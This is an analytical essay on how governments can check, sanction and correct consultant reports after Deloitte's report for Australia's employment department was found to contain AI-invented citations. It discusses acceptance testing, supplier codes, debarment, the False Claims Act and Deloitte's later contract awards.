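Officials may object that checking the references means paying for quality control twice, since consultants charge high fees partly because they promise careful work. The objection is fair if the agency repeats everything the firm did. A full check of 140 references takes about 93 hours, and the government should pay for it only once, in the contractor's price.

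The acceptance test takes much less time. Looking up 140 sources at five minutes each takes under 12 hours, and comparing 40 marked passages with the report at ten minutes each takes almost seven more. If an official's time costs A$100 an hour, the total is about A$1,800, or 0.4% of a A$440,000 contract. Citation checkers could reduce that cost. On a A$20,000 contract with as many references, the same work would cost 9% of the price, so the agency might look up every source and skip the random comparison.

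The Australian department left this work out in July and had to do it after publishing the report. Its staff went through 185 entries in the audit, and also had to deal with the newspaper, Deloitte and the Senate.

A more serious objection is that firms may check less if they know the client will do it. This is a real danger when officials send back a list of errors, as the Australian official did with the broken links, because they are then doing the firm's proofreading for free. Under the acceptance test, the agency can return the report as soon as it finds one invented source. The firm then has to find any others at its own expense, while the agency withholds the final payment.

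## What happens to the firm and the officials after a failure?

Deloitte repaid part of its fee for the Australian report, and the partner in charge was leaving the firm by December 2025. Deloitte was still an approved supplier then, and the Department of Finance was investigating it. Governments can exclude a firm from future contracts, and the US government can sue for three times its losses, but most of these powers are meant for dishonesty or repeated failure, not one careless report. The officials who accept such a report answer to parliament and the public, usually after somebody outside government has found the errors.

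### The duty to report a "significant event"

Australia introduced this duty in May 2023, after a scandal at the consulting firm PwC, where staff had shared confidential information. According to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in procurement* (2025), a briefing for a Senate hearing, the department learned of the scandal from the media. The new clause was supposed to make suppliers report such problems themselves.

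Alexander and Croft describe the standard rules in *The ongoing importance of ethical conduct of suppliers in procurement*. A supplier must immediately report adverse findings or comments by a court, tribunal or professional body that could affect its professional reputation. It must also report any other significant matter that may harm the government's reputation or the supplier's compliance with law and policy. The supplier then writes a plan to fix the problem, revises it until the government approves it, and carries it out at its own cost. A supplier that fails to do this commits a material breach, which typically lets the agency terminate the contract.

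In its letter of 2 September 2025 to the Department of Finance, Deloitte said that its errors did not qualify. It said, without giving reasons, that none of the reports, the newspaper article or the findings of its own review could have a "material adverse impact" on the matters listed in the panel's version of the clause.

This argument would be weak under the standard clause, which covers a significant matter that may harm the government's reputation, even if it comes from a newspaper article rather than a court finding. The employment department had published an invented quotation from a judge, and Media Dragon records that the department's secretary, Natalie James, later told senators the report had "made news around the world". Deloitte's position is easier to defend under the panel's wording, which sets the higher threshold of a "material adverse impact", but the firm was judging the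 importance of its own mistakes.

The Department of Finance does not appear to have published a decision on whether Deloitte was right. Its *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for the February hearings, summarises cases involving four other suppliers but not the Deloitte report.

The duty also failed to give the government early warning. Deloitte discussed the errors with the Department of Finance on 25 August, three days after the newspaper published them, though the firm may not have known about them any sooner. An agency could still make the duty less dependent on the firm's judgement by specifying in the contract which errors the firm must report. For example, the contract could require a firm to tell the agency within two working days of learning that a deliverable contains an invented source or quotation, however minor the firm considers the error.

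### The Senate hearings and the supplier code

Senators questioned the Department of Finance on 8 October 2025 and the employment department the next day. According to the Australian Greens, who wanted harsher action, Finance officials admitted that they had learned of the errors from the press, and called Deloitte's behaviour "troubling" rather than unethical. For the second hearing, the Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025), an official summary, lists the use of AI by the department's consultants as a separate topic from Deloitte.

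The choice between "troubling" and "unethical" matters because of the Commonwealth Supplier Code of Conduct, which has applied since July 2024. If a supplier does not meet the code's ethical requirements, agencies may exclude it from a tender, require it to fix the problem, or cancel its contract.

The Department of Finance was investigating whether Deloitte had breached this code. On 27 October, it asked the firm whether other clients had raised similar concerns about AI, and how the firm had checked that its other work did not contain the same errors. The department also wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year. By 3 December, it was reviewing Deloitte's listing as an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Employment officials told senators that they could seek more money if the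 investigation found a breach.

A careless footnote is hard to treat as a breach of a code about ethical behaviour and business practices. Deloitte also falsely told the Department of Finance that it had explained the cause of the errors to its client, which is more serious. The firm withdrew the statement and called it a misunderstanding, so investigators would have to decide whether to believe that explanation. James said the investigation included Deloitte's conduct "since the first errors were identified", which would cover the statement.

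The Department of Finance does not appear to have announced an outcome. Its twice-yearly reports to the Senate on the code would not include one, because they cover only consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more, and this contract cost about A$440,000. The first three reports listed no breaches.

New procurement rules that took effect on 17 November 2025 make clear that buyers must consider a supplier's ethical conduct when they choose between bids. The Greens wanted stronger measures and had introduced a bill to ban unethical suppliers from federal work for up to five years. The government said it was considering the bill. In June 2026, The Business Times' *KPMG Australia spars with lawmakers amid probe into scandal* (2026) still reported questions about the lack of tighter laws on consultants.

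### Could careless AI use cost a firm future contracts?

The Department of Finance can already suspend a firm from the consultancy panel. It suspended McNair yellowSquares, a research company, in August 2024, notified every federal agency, and lifted the suspension just over a year later. The department did not describe the incidents behind the suspension in its briefing, but McNair's remedies included better data validation, GPS tracking on devices and spot checks by supervisors, which suggests a problem with how staff collected data. An independent review blamed one employee who had ignored company policy. The suspension suggests that a firm is not fully excused when an employee breaks its rules, which is relevant to Deloitte, whose staff also broke an internal policy.

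Australia is also considering a register of suppliers with confirmed serious underperformance, which buyers could consult before awarding a contract. The draft policy covers only digital contracts that are strategically significant or worth more than A$4 million, so it would not apply to a review like Deloitte's. The consultation asked whether to extend the policy to other kinds of contract.

Britain and the United States have more formal systems. Both allow debarment, which bans a supplier from government contracts for a period. Under the UK Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, individual buyers can also exclude a supplier from a tender on grounds listed in the Act. American agencies rate contractors' work on larger contracts in a shared database, which other agencies consult when they compare bids.

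| Test | One report with unchecked AI references | A false statement that staff checked the references |
|---|---|---|
| UK: serious breach of an earlier public contract | Possible, particularly if the breach led to termination, damages or a settlement | Possible on the same basis, and easier to call serious |
| UK: poor performance after a proper chance to improve | Not if the firm corrects the report properly | Only if the firm then fails to put things right |
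| UK: professional misconduct that calls the firm's integrity into question | Unlikely | Likely if the firm knew the statement was false |
| US: performance rating | A low mark for quality is likely | A low mark is likely |
| US: debarment | Unlikely for one report, possible after several | Possible, since it bears on whether the government can trust the firm |

Under the British rule on serious breaches, a settlement over a breach can make the breach serious enough for exclusion, so a firm has a reason to refuse a refund or to call it a goodwill payment. If Deloitte's contract had been British, the firm could have argued that it repaid the last instalment without admitting any breach.

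A British buyer must also consider whether the problem is continuing or likely to happen again. A firm that has compensated its client, disciplined staff and introduced a new checking procedure will have a good case that it is neither. Accepting that case is sensible if the procedure works, but a buyer can't tell whether it does from a policy document alone. Deloitte already had a policy and training when its staff used AI on the citations.

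In the United States, debarment is supposed to protect the government, not punish the firm. Agencies can debar a firm for fraud, wilful failure to perform a contract or a history of unsatisfactory work, normally for no more than three years. They can also suspend a firm temporarily during an investigation. Deloitte's failures in Australia and Canada might look like the start of such a history, but its national firms are separate legal entities, so Deloitte could object to anyone combining their records.

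Performance ratings are the best fit for careless work, because officials do not need to prove what anyone knew or intended. However, a rating may be finished before errors are found, because agencies are expected to complete it within about four months of the end of the work. The Australian errors came to light within that time, but the Canadian ones took about six months, so an official there might already have given the firm a good rating.

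### What must a contractor have known under the False Claims Act?

The US False Claims Act applies to contractors that knowingly submit false claims for payment. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. Schwabe's *Key compliance lessons from the DOJ's 2025 False Claims Act actions* explains that a private person can also sue in the government's name. A successful whistleblower receives a share of the money recovered, so a junior analyst who knows that nobody checked the footnotes has a financial reason to report it.

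"Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government does not have to prove intent to defraud, but an honest mistake or ordinary negligence is not enough.

If an analyst copies a reference from a chatbot into a grants review and forgets to look it up, that is negligent but probably not a false claim. The case for recklessness is much stronger if the team had already found made-up sources in the chatbot's output on the same job, and the firm still sent the report and invoice without checking the remaining references.

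Suppose the contract requires a signed statement that staff opened every source, and nobody opened any. A manager who signs it knowing this has made a false statement to get the firm paid. A manager who signs without asking anyone is probably reckless. This is a good reason to require such a statement, because it is easier to determine whether somebody told the truth than to judge the quality of research.

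American prosecutors already take this approach to cybersecurity. Brenna Jenny, the Justice Department's top official for the Act, said that the department's cyber-fraud cases are "not about data breaches" but "premised on misrepresentations" (JD Supra, *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples*). Similarly, a false statement about checking could be a violation even if all the references turned out to be real, although the government would then struggle to show a loss.

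The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. NYU's *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (2025) predicts that courts will find materiality difficult to judge when an AI model performs badly, because agencies may knowingly accept some errors in a new technology. This is less of a problem with a consultant's report, since no agency knowingly agrees to pay for invented sources. But officials can weaken their own case if they learn of the false references and still pay in full, or announce that the substance of the report has not changed, because the firm will then argue that the references were not material.

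No False Claims Act settlement in 2025 or 2026 appears to have concerned AI-invented content in a deliverable. In the Veterans Affairs decision reported by Nextgov/FCW, the appeals board punished the contractor for altered papers in litigation and did not apply the Act. A lack of enforcement doesn't explain the apparent absence of AI cases, since Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts more than US$1.8 billion in settlements and judgments in the first half of the year.

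The closest comparison is a US$57 million settlement with Tetra Tech, an engineering company, over its work at a former naval shipyard in San Francisco. The Justice Department announced the settlement in August 2026. According to GRC Report, the dispute centered on whether the soil was contaminated. The government was relying on a contractor for facts it could not easily check itself, as it does when it orders a report. Contractors can therefore face very large claims over false findings without any new law about AI.

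### Who answers for the report inside government?

The contract makes the firm accountable to the agency, which is accountable to everyone else. An official who accepts a report confirms that the agency received what it ordered. If the agency publishes the report, it is responsible for telling readers about errors. If it changes a policy because of the report, it is responsible for that decision and cannot defend a bad one by saying that a consultant recommended it.

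In Australia, this responsibility falls mainly on senior officials. Government policy keeps ministers out of individual purchases, which helps prevent favouritism. When reporters asked the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, about the Deloitte report, a spokesman referred them to the department, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). As the department's secretary, James then had to answer senators' questions.

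James told senators that she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to check AI output, but she did not know how many. There is no public sign that any official faced similar consequences. Singling out the person who found the broken links before delivery would have been unfair, since nobody appears to have asked that person to verify the sources. A more senior official decided to accept and publish a report whose references nobody in government had checked.

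Agencies could make this responsibility clearer by requiring the official who accepts a report to sign a short record of the checks made on it. An official would be embarrassed to sign "We tested the links but did not look up the sources" for a report on whether a welfare system is lawful. A minister could also use the record to judge how far to rely on the footnotes.

### How should an agency mark a corrected report?

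The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations dated its September update and said it replaced the 4 July version. Both details were useful, but its mention of "a small number of corrections" was misleading, because Deloitte had also removed an invented quotation attributed to a judge.

Academic journals handle errors better. They publish a notice that explains the error and links to the original paper, and they normally leave a retracted paper online with a clear label, so anyone who relied on it can see what was wrong.

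The department could have written something like "This version removes more than a dozen references to works that do not exist, and a quotation the court never wrote. Deloitte has told the government that generative AI tools produced inaccurate citations. The July version and a full list of changes are available below." The department had all this information by early September, about a month before it published the corrected report.

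A list of changes is particularly important when the contractor replaces a false source with a real one, because it lets readers check whether the new source supports the old claim. The agency should also write to anyone it knows has used the earlier version, such as a parliamentary committee or another department, because people who have downloaded a PDF rarely check for updates.

### What does the government owe the people affected?

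According to the Australian Greens, the system that Deloitte reviewed suspended payments nearly 350,000 times in the first quarter of 2025, affecting more than 280,000 of the roughly 800,000 people who had obligations under it.

There is no evidence that the false references caused anyone to lose a payment. Deloitte's main finding, that it could not give an assurance that the system was lawful, helped the people subject to it. The errors could still have hurt them if officials who disliked the finding had used the false footnotes to dismiss it. Someone appealing against a suspension might also have copied the invented quotation, which favoured welfare recipients, from a government website into a legal argument.

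When a false source or figure supports a decision, the agency should remove it and ask whether the rest of the evidence still justifies the decision. If it does, the agency can record why and let the decision stand. If it does not, the agency should reopen the decision, tell the people affected and restore what they lost where possible. It should not wait for complaints, because a person who loses a benefit or a job will often not know that a consultant's report contributed to the decision.

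The same applies to the other cases. If Newfoundland and Labrador chose a retention bonus because of a study that does not exist, it should reconsider whether the bonus is worth the money. If Wellington's council relied on the surplus of 330 jobs in deciding which roles to cut, its staff should see the corrected figures while they can still challenge the cuts.

### An academic, a journalist and a published report

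The Australian errors could easily have gone unnoticed, because their discovery depended on publication, on Christopher Rudge's knowledge of a colleague's work, and on a journalist who put an academic's concerns to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations.

Rudge could not have read the report if the department had kept it confidential, and he might have passed over the footnote if Deloitte's tools had attributed the false book to a stranger in another country. Outsiders learned that AI had caused the citation errors only because freedom-of-information law forced the two departments to release their letters.

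Governments keep much of the advice they buy private, often for good reasons such as security, commercial secrets or the need for frank advice to ministers. This advice may matter more than a published review because it goes directly to decision-makers.

Governments could bring in outside readers without publishing everything. They could publish reports by default within a fixed period and require a written reason for keeping one secret. For a confidential report, an agency could publish only the reference list, unless the titles would reveal something sensitive. Lisa Burton Crawford could have noticed from the list alone that it attributed two books to her that she never wrote. An agency could also pay a specialist to read the report under a confidentiality agreement. If a day's review costs A$2,000, it would add less than 0.5% to a A$440,000 contract.

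Kaye Sklar of the Open Contracting Partnership, which promotes transparency in public purchasing, told Accounting Times that openness about AI use is especially important when AI informs policy decisions. She is right, but disclosing the use of AI would not have been enough here, because Rudge needed to see the footnotes to find the false book.

### Do large firms have much to fear?

Senator Barbara Pocock doubted that the departure of one partner would change Deloitte's culture. Sceptics can also point out that the government had bought a lot from Deloitte and would find the firm inconvenient to replace. The employment department alone had signed contracts worth almost A$25 million with Deloitte since 2021, according to RealKM, and the refund was about 0.4% of that.

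But the same figure shows how much Deloitte could lose. Losing even a tenth of that work would cost it far more in revenue than the refund did, though it would also save some of the expense of doing the work. The partner also faced a personal consequence, which may deter other partners more than a deduction from the firm's revenue would.

Large firms can lose government work when their integrity is in doubt. After its scandal, PwC sold its government consulting business, agreed not to compete for most federal work for five years, and stopped bidding for new federal contracts from April 2024 to July 2025. The Department of Finance then concluded that agencies should treat PwC like any other supplier, but by the October 2025 hearings the firm had not won a competitive tender since.

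KPMG Australia agreed in June 2026 to stop bidding for new federal work for three months, after a whistleblower alleged that it had mishandled clients' confidential information (Umesh 2026, *KPMG Australia pauses bids for new federal contracts amid governance review*). This was milder than a debarment because KPMG could continue its existing contracts, accept extensions and pursue bids it had already submitted (International Accounting Bulletin 2026). The firm called the agreement "voluntary" in a statement quoted in Michael West Media's *Federal government warns consultancies on standards*. The state of Victoria went further and banned new contracts with the firm (Pavithran 2026, *How a confidential data scandal pushed KPMG into a government contract crisis*).

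In August, KPMG cut 387 jobs. *KPMG Australia cuts 387 jobs as scandal collapses consulting revenue* (Cueto, 2026) linked the cuts to the scandal, but the firm's consulting revenue had fallen by nearly a third over three years, so much of the decline probably came before the pause.

Neither PwC nor KPMG lost work over a careless report. Whether Deloitte did is harder to establish. The Department of Finance has published the number and value of federal consultancy contracts awarded in the second half of 2025:

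| Supplier | 2024–25, full year | July–December 2025 | Half-year value as a share of the previous full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 94 contracts, A$47.1 million | 26 contracts, A$11.8 million | 25% |
| EY | 91 contracts, A$39.0 million | 24 contracts, A$10.3 million | 26% |
| KPMG | 125 contracts, A$32.4 million | 67 contracts, A$34.7 million | 107% |
| Nine large firms together | 456 contracts, A$229.0 million | 193 contracts, A$91.2 million | 40% |
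| All suppliers | 3,397 contracts, A$845.8 million | 1,584 contracts, A$366.4 million | 43% |

If Deloitte had won work at the previous year's pace, its share in the last column would be about 50%. It won half as much, but the drop may not be a penalty, because awards to EY, another of the Big Four accounting firms, fell almost as sharply although EY had no part in the Deloitte affair. The government was also trying to use fewer consultants, and the period starts seven weeks before the newspaper revealed the errors. A few large contracts can also change a firm's total.

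These figures are therefore compatible with a modest penalty or none. Awards from January to May 2026 would be a better test, because Deloitte's errors were public throughout that period and KPMG was still bidding. When KPMG later stopped, some of its work may have gone to Deloitte.
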